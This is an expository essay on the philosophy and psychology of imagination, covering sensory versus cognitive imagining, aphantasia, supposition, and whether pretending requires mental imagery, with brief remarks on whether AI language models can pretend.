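# Sensory and cognitive imagining, and whether pretending requires mental imagery

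## What are sensory imagining, cognitive imagining and pretending?

Imagination is the capacity to think of things without taking them to be actual or present, such as a dinner nobody has cooked yet, a city that never existed, or a war won by the side that in fact lost. Pretending is acting as if something were so, in play, in the theatre or in order to deceive. Philosophers of mind and psychologists tend to study the two together because pretending looks like imagination put into action, and several of them hold that nobody can pretend without imagining. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011), Aristotle, Descartes and Hume all shared a much older view, that nobody can imagine without mental images. Together, the two views imply that a mind without images cannot pretend. This would be a surprising conclusion about people who report having no mental images.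 It would also bear on AI language models, which will voice a character's grief on request and may have nothing like a mental image.

A girl of two and a half might give a tea party with a plastic pot and empty cups. She tilts the pot over a cup and warns her father that the tea is hot. When he knocks the cup over, she fetches a cloth. Most children can join fully in such games by 24 to 28 months, according to *Pretense and imagination* (Liao and Gendler, 2011), a review of the philosophy and psychology of the subject.

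Her tilting, warning and mopping are pretense. They happen in the room, where her father can see them and play along.

She also imagines, as part of the game, that the cup held tea and that the table is now wet. She reasons from these ideas much as she would from beliefs (a full cup that tips over makes a puddle), as children her age did in Alan Leslie's tea-party experiment. But she does not believe them, and she would be astonished to find the cloth damp. This is cognitive imagining, which means imagining that something is the case without believing it.

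She may also picture a brown stream coming from the spout, or hear the sound of pouring in her head. If so, she is doing sensory imagining, which is imagining that uses mental images. An onlooker could not tell from her behaviour whether she is doing this, because she could tilt the pot in the same way without any mental images.

When she lies in bed that night and goes through the whole party again without moving, she is imagining but not pretending. Her father, after forty of these cups, may be lifting and sipping with his mind entirely on tomorrow's meeting. Most philosophers accept that a person can imagine without pretending, as Liao and Gendler note, but only some accept that a person can pretend without imagining, so saying that the distracted father is still pretending means taking a side in that dispute.

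People use the word "pretending" for much more than tea parties. In *What it is to pretend* (2014), Peter Langland-Hassan gives the examples of a three-year-old girl who crawls about meowing, an unemployed man who dresses as a security guard to get at a bank vault, and Tom Hanks yelling at a volleyball during the filming of *Castaway*. The man wants people to believe something false, while the girl doesn't and isn't disappointed when everyone still thinks she is a girl. Hanks is at work and entirely serious. An account of pretending has to cover all of these cases, and Hanks's shows that people can pretend by talking as well as by moving.

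Some writers, following Gilbert Ryle, use "pretense" and "imagination" for the same thing. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen, in *Imagination Is Where the Action Is* (2011), uses "pretend" only for bodily behaviour and "imagine" only for mental activity. His convention is more useful here because Ryle's usage makes the claim that pretending requires imagining true by definition.

### "Imagine" as the name of an attitude and of a format

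The verb "imagine" covers both what the girl takes to be so and what she pictures. Van Leeuwen separated these meanings in a two-part article, *The Meanings of 'Imagine'* (2013 and 2014), and most of the later literature builds on his distinction.

The verb "imagine" can name an attitude, which is a stance toward some content. A person can believe that King's College is on fire, fear that it is, or treat the fire as fictional, and these are different attitudes toward the same content. The verb can also name a format, which is the kind of representation that carries the content, such as a mental image or something more like a sentence. A drawn map and a page of written directions differ in format, but either can describe a real place like Norway or a fictional one like Narnia, so the format doesn't show whether the place exists.

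The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the King's College fire to show how the meanings combine. Someone who visualizes the blaze while regarding it as fiction is imagining in both senses. Someone who reads a news alert about the fire, believes it and pictures the flames has the image without the imaginative attitude. In *Imagination and Action*, Van Leeuwen gives a more everyday example of an image that is part of a belief. A person crossing a dark bedroom steers around an armchair she cannot see, guided by an image of where it stands. When she strokes a cat that is not there, an image guides her hand in the same way, but it is part of something she imagines.

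Cases of the attitude without the image are harder to agree on. Van Leeuwen's example in *Pennywise Parsimony* is the suggestion that the present year is 2004. A listener can entertain this at once without believing it, and it is not obvious what they would picture. Amy Kind, a philosopher who defends the older view that imagining requires images, would not accept such a case as it stands.

| | With a mental image | Without a mental image |
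|---|---|---|
| **Believing** | Steering around an armchair in the dark | Believing that it is after 7 p.m. |
| **Imagining, as an attitude** | Stroking a cat that is not there; daydreaming of a flight to the moon | Imagining that the year is 2004 (disputed) |

Most of the report's subject lies in the bottom right-hand cell.

A belief can contain a mental image, as the armchair example shows, and so can imagining *that* something is so. The girl who imagines that the tea is hot may picture steam, but her state is cognitive imagining whether or not she does. Confusing these meanings makes it easy to deny either point, and Van Leeuwen thinks both mistakes are common among philosophers. The dispute is over whether cognitive imagining can ever occur with no image at all.

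A person can also imagine something that she believes. Once the cup has tipped over, the girl imagines that it is empty. She also knows that it is empty, as it has been all afternoon, so she both imagines and believes the same content.

Sensory imagining is also called "imagistic" or "perceptual" imagining. In *Why We Need Imagination*, Kind uses "sensory" a little more broadly to include imagining experiences in general, so it covers imagining the panic of finding one's dogs gone as well as picturing their guilty faces. Cognitive imagining is also called "attitude", "propositional" or "belief-like" imagining. Kind reports that Alvin Goldman calls it "suppositional imagination", an unfortunate name because many philosophers want to distinguish supposing from imagining.

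"Propositional" also needs some care, since strictly it describes imagining that something is so (that there is a tree in the garden) as opposed to imagining an object (a tree). Salis (2014), in *Imagination*, gives the standard case against equating imagining an object with picturing it. Descartes observed that one may be unable to visualize a chiliagon, a figure with a thousand sides, though one can understand its definition and calculate with it. Stephen Yablo replied that people can imagine a chiliagon without an image of it. Salis also sets aside two everyday uses of "imagination". A child who takes a shadow in the corridor for a monster has misperceived it, and a very creative person may or may not be imagining when she has her ideas.

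### Imagery, supposition and aphantasia

Mental imagery is perception-like representation triggered by something other than the matching stimulus, such as picturing an apple with the eyes closed or having a tune in one's head. It can occur in any of the senses, though philosophers mostly discuss vision. They disagree about whether it has to be conscious. According to Van Leeuwen, Langland-Hassan counts as imagery only states that *seem* image-like or sensory to the person who has them. This definition rules out imagery that a person has without noticing. A definition that requires only a resemblance to perception and the absence of the matching stimulus allows for unconscious imagery. The choice of definition therefore determines who counts as lacking imagery.

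To suppose something is to take it as given in order to reason from it. A mathematician who wants to prove that there is no largest prime supposes that there is one and derives a contradiction. A voter might suppose that a candidate wins and work out what would happen to the economy. Kind stresses that supposing is easy. One can suppose anything for the sake of argument, even things one thinks impossible, whereas imagining can be difficult and people sometimes resist it. Van Leeuwen also separates supposing from the imagining that goes into play and fiction, while admitting that making the distinction rigorous "is another project". Other philosophers treat supposition as a form of cognitive imagining. If they are right, anyone who can follow a proof by contradiction without mental images can imagine without them.

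Aphantasia is the reported inability to form mental images, usually visual ones but in some people images of every kind. Francis Galton noticed in the nineteenth century that people differ widely in their ability to visualize, but systematic research is recent. *Living and learning with a blind mind's eye* (2025), an article on college students with aphantasia, puts its frequency at about 2 to 5 percent of the population. Such figures depend on how researchers define the condition, and *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* (2024) found that cut-off scores vary from study to study and that some definitions fail to separate voluntary from involuntary images. The inability is called "reported" partly because people with aphantasia may form images without having conscious access to them, a possibility that *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* (2025) discusses.

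### From no imagery to no pretending

With these terms in place, the line of thought from the opening becomes an argument in four steps.

1. Imagining needs mental imagery.
2. Pretending needs imagining.
3. This person, or this system, has no mental imagery.
4. So this person, or this system, cannot pretend.

The conclusion follows only if "imagining" means the same thing in both of the first two steps. If it means sensory imagining, step 1 is true by definition, but step 2 becomes the bold claim that nobody can host a pretend tea party without seeing, hearing or otherwise imaging something in the mind. If it means cognitive imagining, step 2 is quite plausible, but step 1 is the claim that Kind and her opponents dispute. Much of the argument's appeal may come from using the sensory meaning in step 1 and the cognitive meaning in step 2. This is a real risk, because philosophers use "imagining"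 to explain very different things. In *The Heterogeneity of the Imagination*, Kind examines four jobs they have given it, including its role in pretense, and concludes that no single mental activity could do them all.

A single clear case of imagining without an image would refute step 1, the claim that imagining needs imagery. It is not enough to find something imagined that no image could capture by itself. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person can use the same mental picture of a suitcase to imagine either a suitcase alone in the living room or a suitcase with a cat hidden behind it. Something other than the picture must determine which of these the person is imagining, but the person still has a picture in mind.

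A case of pretense guided entirely by mental states other than imagining would refute the claim that pretending requires imagining. The distracted father may be such a case, if he is acting on a belief about how tea parties go and a wish to please his daughter. Langland-Hassan argues that beliefs, desires and intentions are enough to distinguish the child, the false guard and the actor from people who are acting sincerely. He is willing to call pretending imaginative in some sense, so he could accept the wording of step 2 of the four-step argument. But the imagining he has in mind consists of ordinary states such as beliefs, which don't require images, so on his view step 1 fails.

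The claim that a person has no imagery would be false if she had images that she does not notice or cannot summon, or if she lacked visual images but could still hear a tune in her head. For a machine, an internal representation that functions as an image would refute the claim. Here too, "imagery" must keep the same meaning throughout the argument. If imagining requires conscious imagery, then finding unconscious images in a person with aphantasia does not block the conclusion about her.

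A person who has no mental imagery but plainly pretends would be a counterexample to the conclusion. Such a person would show that at least one premise is false, but not which one.

### What pretending is, and how people do it

The word "needs" also matters, because whether pretending needs mental imagery is a different question from whether people usually use imagery when they pretend. Most people use paper or a phone to multiply two four-digit numbers, but someone who does it in her head has still multiplied them. An accurate survey of how people multiply would not establish what multiplication is.

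Pretending raises the same two questions. The first is what makes an act pretense, so that tilting an empty pot counts as pouring pretend tea and not as checking whether the spout drips. Langland-Hassan tries to answer this question. The second is which mental states people draw on when they pretend, and *Imagination Is Where the Action Is* addresses that one. Van Leeuwen argues there that mental imagery blends into what the pretender perceives and so gives her something to act on. A girl, for example, sees a real cup and images the tea in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among the theorists who hold that imagination is essential to guiding pretense, but his own wording is more modest. His thesis begins "There exists a form of imagining", and such a form can exist, and explain a great deal of human play, even if not every possible pretender has to use it. Langland-Hassan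 also reads him as proposing states that are often involved in pretense, not as defining it.

The argument needs a stronger premise to rule out pretending by machines than to rule it out for people with aphantasia. If imagery is only the usual means of pretending, and people have others, a person with aphantasia can still pretend. If human brains have no other means, she cannot, but this would not show that a machine built differently cannot. The argument rules out the machine only if imagery is part of what pretending is, or at least something every possible pretender must have. Experiments on children and adults can support the claims about people, but even if every child tested pictured the tea, that would not establish the claim about every possible pretender.

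## Must every act of imagining contain a mental image?

Aristotle, Descartes and Hume all tied imagining to mental images. Aristotle held that even thinking requires them, writing that "the soul never thinks without an image", a line Eric Schwitzgebel quotes in *Galton's Other Folly*. Descartes allowed that he could understand a chiliagon, a thousand-sided figure, without an image, but he did not count this as imagining it, which would have taken a further effort of mind. He could therefore reply to people who report imagining something without an image that they have understood it but not imagined it. Versions of this reply recur throughout the modern dispute.

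By the end of the twentieth century, the older view that imagining requires imagery had lost most of its following. Philosophers of fiction in particular had come to treat imagining as an attitude toward a proposition, much like belief, and several wrote outright that it need not involve imagery. Kind (2001), in *Putting the Image Back in Imagination*, tried to reverse this decline, which she blamed on two worries. The first is that mental images are hard to fit into a scientific account of the mind, since there are no pictures to be found in the brain. The second is that it seems easy to think of people who imagine things without picturing them.

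### Kind's case for the image

Kind claims that an image is necessary for imagining but not sufficient, since beliefs and memories can contain images too. Her argument, as Stokes presents it in *Mental imagery and fiction*, is an inference to the best explanation. Kind thinks a theory of imagining has to explain three features. Imagining is directed at something, such as an explosion. It is active, because the person does it, whereas the sight of a real explosion happens to her. And it has a phenomenal character, meaning that there is something it is like to do it. A mental image would explain all three, because it is an image of something, the person usually calls it up herself, and it has a look or a sound. Kind concludes that no theory without images explains them as well.

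A mental image need not be visual. Kind's *Imagery and Imagination*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, takes examples from the philosopher Zeno Vendler, such as imagining the smell of frying onions or a pain in a molar. It counts the imagined pain as an image too, though pain belongs to none of the five traditional senses.

Critics had long objected that the older view makes images the things we imagine. A person who imagines Bill Clinton is thinking about Clinton, not about a picture in her head. Kind replies that a portrait painter uses paint to capture Clinton, but the painter's subject is still Clinton rather than the paint. In the same way, the image *captures* the object of an imagining, meaning that it is how the person brings to mind whoever or whatever she is imagining.

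Kind accepts that the same image can go with different imaginings, and different images with the same one, but she denies that this makes the image dispensable. One drawing of a man on a slope can serve to imagine him trudging uphill or moonwalking down it, and a person who imagines a cat on a mat may picture a realistic cat or a cartoon one. Dominic Gregory, in *Imagination and Mental Imagery* (2016), calls a view like hers "impure" imagery essentialism, on which the images fix at least part of the content of every imagining. On the "pure" version, they fix all of it.

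### The cat behind the suitcase

The example of the cat hidden behind a suitcase comes from Christopher Peacocke. Peter Kung later developed Peacocke's approach into a theory of what determines the rest of the content. In this theory, an imagining consists of an image, with its colours, shapes and sounds, and *assigned content*, which is the labels and stipulations that come with the image.

Antonia Peacocke's *Beyond the Mental Image* explains the theory with the example of a corgi. Someone pictures a fluffy tan and white animal, labels it a corgi, and stipulates that his name is Fergus and that he belongs to Elizabeth II. The label and stipulations don't change the image. The same person can likewise use a still image of a horse to imagine a horse galloping, or an image of some man to imagine James K. Polk, whose face she has never seen.

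This suits Kind's view, because the assigned content can include whatever the image cannot show, while the image still captures the object. Peacocke agrees that the image must contribute something to what is imagined. Suppose someone tries to imagine a basketball game, but her only image is of a chimera. Peacocke argues that she may be thinking about basketball, but she isn't imagining it.

Philosophers disagree about how a mental image is related to its meaning. Nick Wiltsher holds that a person needs concepts to produce even the simplest image, so the image already has its meaning and there is no further content to assign. Kung had denied that people first make a picture and then label it, and Peacocke doubts that Kung's view is far from Wiltsher's. Both views are compatible with Kind's, since both keep the image.

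Peacocke's own objection is more serious. A dreamer may see the farmhouse from the film *Ratatouille* and take it to be her childhood home, though she grew up in a city. She didn't choose the image or stipulate what it was. Similarly, a novelist may suddenly be struck by the idea of an eleven-year-old girl who is a spy, though nothing in the girl's looks shows this. Peacocke uses these cases against Kung and Wiltsher, who both treat the extra content as something the imaginer adds. The cases also bear on Kind's claim that imagining is active. Kind could say that dreams are not imaginings, or limit her theory to people who are awake and trying to imagine something, but then it would not cover everything people call imagination.

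The two-component view also gives Kind's opponents an argument. When someone imagines a cat behind a suitcase, the image shows the suitcase but not the cat, so assigned content can pick out an object that isn't pictured. Kind's opponents can then ask why assigned content needs an image at all. Wiltsher's answer, as Peacocke reports it, is that assigned content is *about* what the person pictures. That works for the cat, which is imagined as behind the pictured suitcase, but it would not help with content that has no tie to anything pictured. Peacocke allows that cognitive imagining may involve no imagery, and she defends the need for an image only in sensory imagining.

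### Contents that nobody can picture

In 1949, Gilbert Ryle gave several well-known examples of people who, he thought, may exercise their imaginations without mental images: a witness lying on the stand, an inventor considering her machine, a novelist working out a plot and children playing at bears. The children can growl and make dens out of sofa cushions without picturing furry paws or a den in the snow.

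One reply is that Ryle confuses being imaginative with imagining. A cook can be imaginative with leftovers while thinking only of the leftovers. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that this reply doesn't work in every case. In Alan White's example, a person imagines that her neighbours envy her. She is plainly imagining something, but what she imagines has no look or sound that an image could copy.

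Later writers looked for examples that are harder to picture. Van Leeuwen's example is imagining, while reading *The Lord of the Rings*, that elves can live forever. He says he couldn't imagine this with imagery because it would take too long. David Chalmers, who has written on whether conceiving of something shows it to be possible, points to situations that nobody could perceive and to pairs of situations that would look exactly alike. Langland-Hassan adds the unobservable particles of physics and more everyday cases, such as a judge whom a lawyer asks to imagine the absurd lawsuits that would follow from a precedent, or a mathematician who imagines different ways of solving an equation. It is not clear that the judge or the mathematician needs to form an image.

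Kind answers that people in such cases have too many images to choose from, which is easy to mistake for having none. Stokes reports her response to the request to imagine Clinton doing budget calculations in his head. One person might picture him with his face scrunched up, another might picture him staring out of a window, and a third might put him in the shower. On her view, the imagining requires some image, but no particular one. The same reply extends to the harder examples. The reader of Tolkien could picture some very old-looking elves, the judge a crowded courtroom, and the mathematician numerals on a page.

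This reply is adequate for the elf example. An image of an ancient-looking elf could equally depict an elf who will die next week, so it doesn't represent "forever". But it may represent "elf", and Kind never said that an image must represent the whole content. Van Leeuwen's example therefore refutes the pure version of the view but not Kind's. The same is true of Chalmers's lookalikes, which are analogous to the suitcase with and without its cat.

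A mental image of the numeral 7, like a written word, contributes to a thought about the number only if the person already understands it. If images of symbols are enough, then presumably so is the sound of the words "elves live forever" in someone's head, and almost anyone who thinks in words imagines with images whatever she thinks about. Kind's claim would survive, but it would no longer be Descartes's view, since he could easily have pictured the word "chiliagon" without coming any closer to imagining the thousand-sided figure.

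A person may also be able to picture something without having to. The judge might picture a crowded courtroom, but that doesn't show that she must, or that she would have failed to do what the lawyer asked if she hadn't. Stokes presses this point by sorting the examples. For some contents, many different images would do, and these cases don't threaten Kind's view. For others, an image seems possible but unnecessary. His example is a doctor's realization that she will have to tell a patient that his DNA matches neither of his parents. A reader could picture a doctor with a clipboard, but it is hard to see what would go wrong if the reader didn't.

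Stokes thinks no suitable image exists for a last group of cases. One is the sentence "The invisible time travel machine was now complete." A reader who pictures a DeLorean has wrongly pictured a visible car. Kind has a better reply than Stokes allows. The reader could picture an empty workshop and stipulate that the machine is standing in it, much as she stipulates a cat behind a suitcase. But the image then captures the workshop and not the machine, which the reader picks out by stipulation alone. This weakens the reply, because capturing the object was supposed to be what made the image essential.

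### Reading a novel

Stokes suspects that single sentences made up by philosophers are too easy to argue over, so he turns to real novels. In *Catch-22*, the best squadron of the week wins a pennant, which Yossarian finds absurd because it brings no money or privileges. In Kurt Vonnegut's *Breakfast of Champions*, one nation among a quadrillion has a law against dipping its flag to any person or thing. The narrator of *On the Road* wakes in a cheap hotel and for about fifteen seconds doesn't know who he is.

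A reader can picture Yossarian, a flag or a cracked ceiling, but it is hard to see what image could capture a quadrillion nations, a law, or not knowing who one is. Novels are full of things like these to imagine. Stokes finds it implausible that a competent reader forms a fitting image for each one, and a single exception would show that not every act of imagining contains a mental image.

He supports this with experiments by Benjamin Bergen and colleagues (2007). Participants looked at a cross in the middle of a screen while they heard a short sentence, such as "The mule climbed" or "The chair toppled". A fifth of a second later, a circle or a square flashed at the top, bottom, left or right of the screen, and they pressed a key to report which shape it was. Nobody asked them to picture anything. After a sentence about upward motion, they were slower to identify a shape at the top. Nouns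 had the same effect, as in "The ceiling cracked". Psychologists usually take this sort of interference as a sign of visual imagery, because they assume that the image and the shape compete for the same part of the visual system.

The effect disappeared when the motion was metaphorical. "Oil prices climbed above $51 per barrel" did not slow people down, although a sentence about a drainpipe climbing the back wall of a house did. Sentences about quantities, such as "The figures doubled", did not slow them down either, even though people associate "double" with upward movement. Bergen and colleagues concluded that the interference came from an image matching the meaning of the whole sentence rather than from a single word.

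Stokes takes the results to suggest that people often understand figurative and abstract language without imagery, or at least that they don't form images fast enough to keep up with the text. He admits that the experiment might miss images that form later. The method detects only images in the upper or lower part of the visual field, so if someone heard about oil prices and pictured a barrel in the middle of the screen, her reaction times might not show it. The participants were also only listening to sentences, so a defender of Kind could say that they understood "The figures doubled" without imagining anything.

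The same reply can be made about the novels, that a reader who formed no image merely understood the words. Stokes agrees that readers don't imagine every sentence they read, but he argues that mere understanding or supposing is too passive to explain why they laugh at Yossarian's opinion of prizes and wonder about the law on flags. Belief can't explain these responses either, because readers know that the stories are fiction, so imagining is the remaining explanation.

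This argument by elimination is weaker than it looks. Yossarian's point is that medals and trophies are worthless, and a person could read the same point in a newspaper column about the real Olympics, understand it and laugh. If understanding can make people laugh at the column, it may do the same for the novel. The case of the man who wakes up not knowing who he is supports Stokes better, since a reader who feels melancholy on his behalf is doing more than understanding the sentences.

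That example also bears on the phenomenal character of imagining, on which Stokes thinks Kind's argument finally rests. Even if there is always something it is like to imagine, an image need not supply that experience, since an emotion could, and perhaps so could thinking itself. A reader who feels for the man in the hotel or puzzles over the flag is having an experience, whether or not she pictures anything. No one disputes that emotions have a feel of their own, though some philosophers deny that thinking does. Stokes argues that if Kind insists the experience has to be *sensory*, she is assuming what she set out to prove.

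A theory that defines imagining by experience instead of images still faces these counterexamples. Vendler held that all imagining consists of imagined experience. On his view, imagining swimming in cold water means calling up the salt taste and the pull of the waves, and imagining oneself from outside, head bobbing in the sea, means imagining the experience of seeing that. But a person can imagine that there is life on Mars without imagining that she sees any. Vendler had to say that this is reasoning and not real imagining, which was also Descartes's answer.

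### Why Langland-Hassan calls it a stalemate

Langland-Hassan thinks that some imaginings contain no image, but he admits that this is hard to establish. He rejects the quick argument for it from grammar. Alvin Goldman described a kind of imagining that people report with a "that"-clause and added that it has no sensory aspect. But using a "that"-clause doesn't imply that the sensory aspect is missing. If someone says that Jim is imagining that he is skiing in the Alps, it would be very odd to add that of course Jim is picturing nothing.

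Langland-Hassan's own arguments use the examples of the judge and the mathematician, along with an argument from pretending that belongs with his theory of pretense. When a critic objects that the judge must be picturing something, Langland-Hassan replies that if people can generally think complex thoughts without images, it is hard to see why they would need images to think about an absurd lawsuit. If they can't, then images are essential to all thinking, as Aristotle held, and the dispute is no longer about imagining in particular.

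Kind therefore needs a reason why imagining should differ from other thinking in this way. Her reason is that whatever she imagines, her imagining has an experiential aspect, and she writes that a mental exercise without one would not be an act of imagining. Langland-Hassan replies that other people say they imagine without any such experience, and that she neither gives a reason to doubt them nor seriously questions their examples. He concludes that "we have, at best, a stalemate."

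The last charge is a little unfair to Kind, given how she handles the example of Clinton and his budget, but it is right about the structure of the dispute. Each time a critic describes an imagining with no image, Kind can reply that there was an image after all, or that the person was only supposing or understanding. These replies are consistent with her theory, but someone who didn't already accept it would have no reason to believe them. The critics are in a similar position, because they can describe the judge as imagining without an image, but the example is only as strong as their confidence that such a judge is possible.

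Langland-Hassan assumes that imageless imagining exists. If he is wrong, he will have explained more than he needed to, whereas wrongly assuming that it doesn't exist would leave part of the subject out of his theory of imagination. This is a sensible way to begin a theory, but it is not evidence against Kind, who holds that imagining needs imagery. That claim is the opening premise of the argument from no imagery to no pretending, and it is unproven and faces several awkward cases.

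### Looking inward

One way to test whether imagining requires a mental image is to imagine that elves live forever and check whether an image comes to mind. Psychologists tried similar tests on thought at the start of the twentieth century, and their reports conflicted. Oswald Külpe and his collaborators reported thoughts with no imagery, not even of a word, such as the thought that Darwin explains purpose by chance. Edward Titchener rejected such reports. He claimed that images regularly came to him even for abstract ideas. His image for the idea of *meaning* was the blue-grey tip of a kind of scoop, with a bit of yellow about it, digging into dark, plastic-looking material.

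Schwitzgebel uses this story in arguing against trusting people's reports of their own imagery. Each man may have been right about himself and wrong only about everyone else, or one of them may have been mistaken about his own mind. Schwitzgebel thinks the second is more likely, partly because questions about imagery are so hard to answer. Someone who pictures the front of her house can ask herself whether the chimney stays clear while she attends to the door, and whether the bricks had a colour before she wondered about it. Most of the people he has interviewed become unsure at some point.

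Schwitzgebel also looks for effects that differences in imagery ought to have. The standard measure is the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire, in which people form about sixteen images, such as a relative or a rising sun, and rate each from "perfectly clear and as vivid as normal vision" down to no image at all. If the ratings were accurate, people with vivid imagery should do much better than others at tasks in which imagery would help. A 1995 review by Stuart McKelvie found no relation between the ratings and the ability to rotate shapes mentally, and only an inconsistent one with visual memory. McKelvie still judged the questionnaire more valid than not. Schwitzgebel thinks this was too generous, though he grants that all the evidence is indirect. But a 2011 study by Joel Pearson and colleagues, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Mental Imagery*,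 found that people's estimates of their own vividness were quite reliable.

The scale's wording may be part of the problem. Its lowest rating is for people who only "know" that they are thinking of the object. *Vividness of mental imagery reflects a broad range of internally generated visual experiences* points out that someone who has images but does not see them in front of her might choose this rating because she takes "see" literally.

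Perfect introspection would not settle Kind's claim either, because a person can notice that an image is present without being able to tell whether it is needed. Even if Titchener was entirely right that the scoop accompanied his thought about meaning, it is hard to believe that it captured meaning for him, or that he would have lost the thought without it.

People seem to build theories on what they find in themselves. In 1891 A. Fraser suggested that Hobbes, Locke, Berkeley and Hume disagreed partly because some of them had more vivid imagery than others. Reisberg, Pearson and Kosslyn (2003) tested a similar suggestion on theorists of their own time, who were divided by the "imagery debate" of the 1970s and after over whether mental images represent things as pictures do or as descriptions do. Kosslyn was the leading defender of the picture view. They compared people's initial theoretical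 intuitions about imagery with their scores on the vividness questionnaire and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found a correlation.

The finding is suggestive but limited. It concerns people's initial views, which may have changed with later evidence. Vividness was measured with the questionnaire that Schwitzgebel distrusts, and the correlation could run in either direction, since someone who already thinks of images as pictures may be readier to call her own images clear. The finding also concerns a different dispute, in which both sides agreed that people have images but disagreed about what produces them. Nobody can find that out by introspection, just as nobody could tell from a picture of a rabbit on the front of a box whether a slide projector or a computer inside was producing it.

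Thomas (1989), in *Experience and Theory as Determinants of Attitudes toward Mental Representation*, warned against explaining disputes like the one between Kind and her critics by supposing that the theorists have different minds and each describes her own. Saying that vivid images lead a theorist to one view and faint images to another already takes a position on how much images matter to thinking, which is one of the things in dispute.

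## Are sensory imagining, cognitive imagining and supposing separate kinds of state?

Kind can reply to an example of imagining without an image by saying that the person was only supposing. This reply works only if supposing is not a way of imagining, and philosophers disagree about that. They also disagree about whether picturing a fire and imagining that there is a fire have anything in common besides being called "imagining".

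In *Recreative Minds* (2002), Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft argued that imagination is a capacity to re-create, or simulate, other mental states. They started from people's ability to project themselves into perspectives other than their own. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, someone who visualizes the Statue of Liberty simulates seeing it, and someone who imagines that she is in New York City simulates believing that she is. Sensory imagining therefore has perception as its counterpart, and cognitive imagining has belief. This would explain why the girl at the pretend tea party concludes that the table is wet when the cup tips over, since she draws the same conclusion from imagining something as she would from believing it. Currie and Ravenscroft admit that their theory leaves out the more creative forms of imagination.

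If they are right, cognitive imagining needs an image only if the belief it simulates would need one. Few people think that believing it is after 7 p.m. requires an image, so the claim that all imagining needs imagery would be false.

### What the two kinds are supposed to share

Langland-Hassan objects that "re-create" means different things in the two halves of the theory. Picturing a fire re-creates the format of seeing one, which is presumably picture-like, while imagining that there is a fire re-creates part of the function of believing it, such as the conclusions a person draws. Because these likenesses differ, they don't make the two states members of one kind. Langland-Hassan compares "imagine" to "bat", which names both an animal and a piece of sports equipment.

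Margherita Arcangeli, in *Imagination Between Bats and Cats*, answers that the objection confuses sensory imagining with the use of mental images. She agrees that using an image is a matter of format. But on her view, sensory imagining re-creates perception in the same way that cognitive imagining re-creates belief, by taking on some of its function and some of what it is like to have it. The likeness is partial in both cases. Picturing a fire in the kitchen doesn't make a person believe that there is one, as seeing it would, and imagining that there is a fire doesn't make a person fetch an extinguisher, as believing it would. Arcangeli thinks the varieties of imagination all belong to one kind, as the varieties of cat do.

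In his reply to Arcangeli, Langland-Hassan says that an imagining on her theory has an "A side", which is whatever it copies from another state, and a "B side", which is whatever makes it an imagining. He sees a problem with each. For the A side, he asks which state someone re-creates when she remembers a friend's birthday party. She seems to re-create the experience of seeing it, but her memory also resembles a belief, since she takes the party to have gone a certain way and reasons from this. For the B side, he points out that belief resembles imagining as much as imagining resembles belief, so the resemblance alone can't show which is the copy. Settling that requires knowing what all imaginings have in common, and Langland-Hassan has not seen anyone explain this satisfactorily.

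Arcangeli thinks the birthday case probably involves both a perception-like imagining and a belief-like imagining, which is reasonable, since people often do several mental things at once. She concedes more on the B side. She doubts that the sides can be separated so neatly, but agrees that a full theory must say what makes a state imaginative. She writes that a satisfying account "is yet to come", though her own book makes a start on one. Until someone provides it, the claim that sensory and cognitive imagining belong to one family is a plausible guess. That family may also have to include more kinds of state. Shen-yi Liao and Tyler Doggett pointed out in 2014 that the reasons for positing imaginative beliefs tend to be reasons for positing imaginative desires and intentions as well, and Langland-Hassan adds imaginative imaginings.

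### Imagery as an attitude and imagery as a content

The phrase "mental imagery" itself causes some of this confusion. In *The Two Faces of Mental Imagery*, Arcangeli (2020) says that philosophers use it in two senses. It can mean a perception-like attitude, the one a person takes when she visually imagines an absent flower or imagines a passage of music while wearing earplugs. It can also mean a kind of content, which a person can have through various attitudes.

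Van Leeuwen had already separated attitude from format in the meaning of "imagine", but recognized only one imaginative attitude, treating something as fictional, which may or may not use images. Arcangeli recognizes more than one, including a perception-like attitude and a belief-like one. She uses "sensory imagination" only for the perception-like attitude, which is narrower than the common use of the term for any imagining that uses images.

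A belief can contain an image, as the example of the armchair in the dark showed, and Arcangeli adds in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that desire and memory can also use imagery without imagination. Brain scans or reaction times that reveal imagery therefore do not show that someone is imagining, although discoveries about imagery are commonly treated as discoveries about imagination.

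The attitude can also occur without the imagery, at least on some definitions. In 1910 the psychologist C. W. Perky asked people to imagine objects such as a banana or a leaf while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects onto a screen. They did not notice the pictures, and as far as they could tell they were imagining the objects. But the pictures contributed to their experience, and most definitions of mental imagery exclude representations that a matching stimulus directly triggers.

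Many philosophers contrast "sensory" with "propositional" imagining, which causes another confusion. Arcangeli (2024), in *Book Symposium*, a discussion of a book by Bence Nanay, points out that "sensory" describes a kind of content, while "propositional" describes a kind of structure. If people can see *that* a cup is empty, they can presumably also picture that it is empty, and this imagining would be both. She prefers "perception-like" and "belief-like", which name attitudes. Her terms also leave room for imaginings that resemble desires or hopes, which "propositional imagination" doesn't distinguish from the rest.

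Whether imagery is a kind of content or an attitude affects what a lack of imagery would mean, though it doesn't settle whether anyone can imagine that something is so without an image. If imagery is one sort of content among others, a person without it has less material to imagine with but may still have every attitude that other people have. If imagery were the attitude itself, she would lack a whole way of imagining.

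### What a person does when she supposes

Arcangeli's book *Supposition and the Imaginative Realm* is about supposing, the state that Kind's reply depends on. Philosophers had tended to describe supposing by what it lacks, such as images, feelings and involvement in a story. In *Book Symposium*, a summary of the book, Arcangeli adds some positive features. Supposing is free, since a person can suppose almost anything. It is also fixed, since once she has supposed something she must keep treating it as true. A storyteller can change a detail that causes problems in the plot, but a mathematician who supposes that there is a largest prime must keep that supposition even when it leads to a contradiction, because she is looking for the contradiction.

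These features help to distinguish supposing from belief, because people can't believe things at will or regardless of whether they are true. Arcangeli argues that supposing is also more than *entertaining* a thought, which means having it in mind without taking a stance on it.

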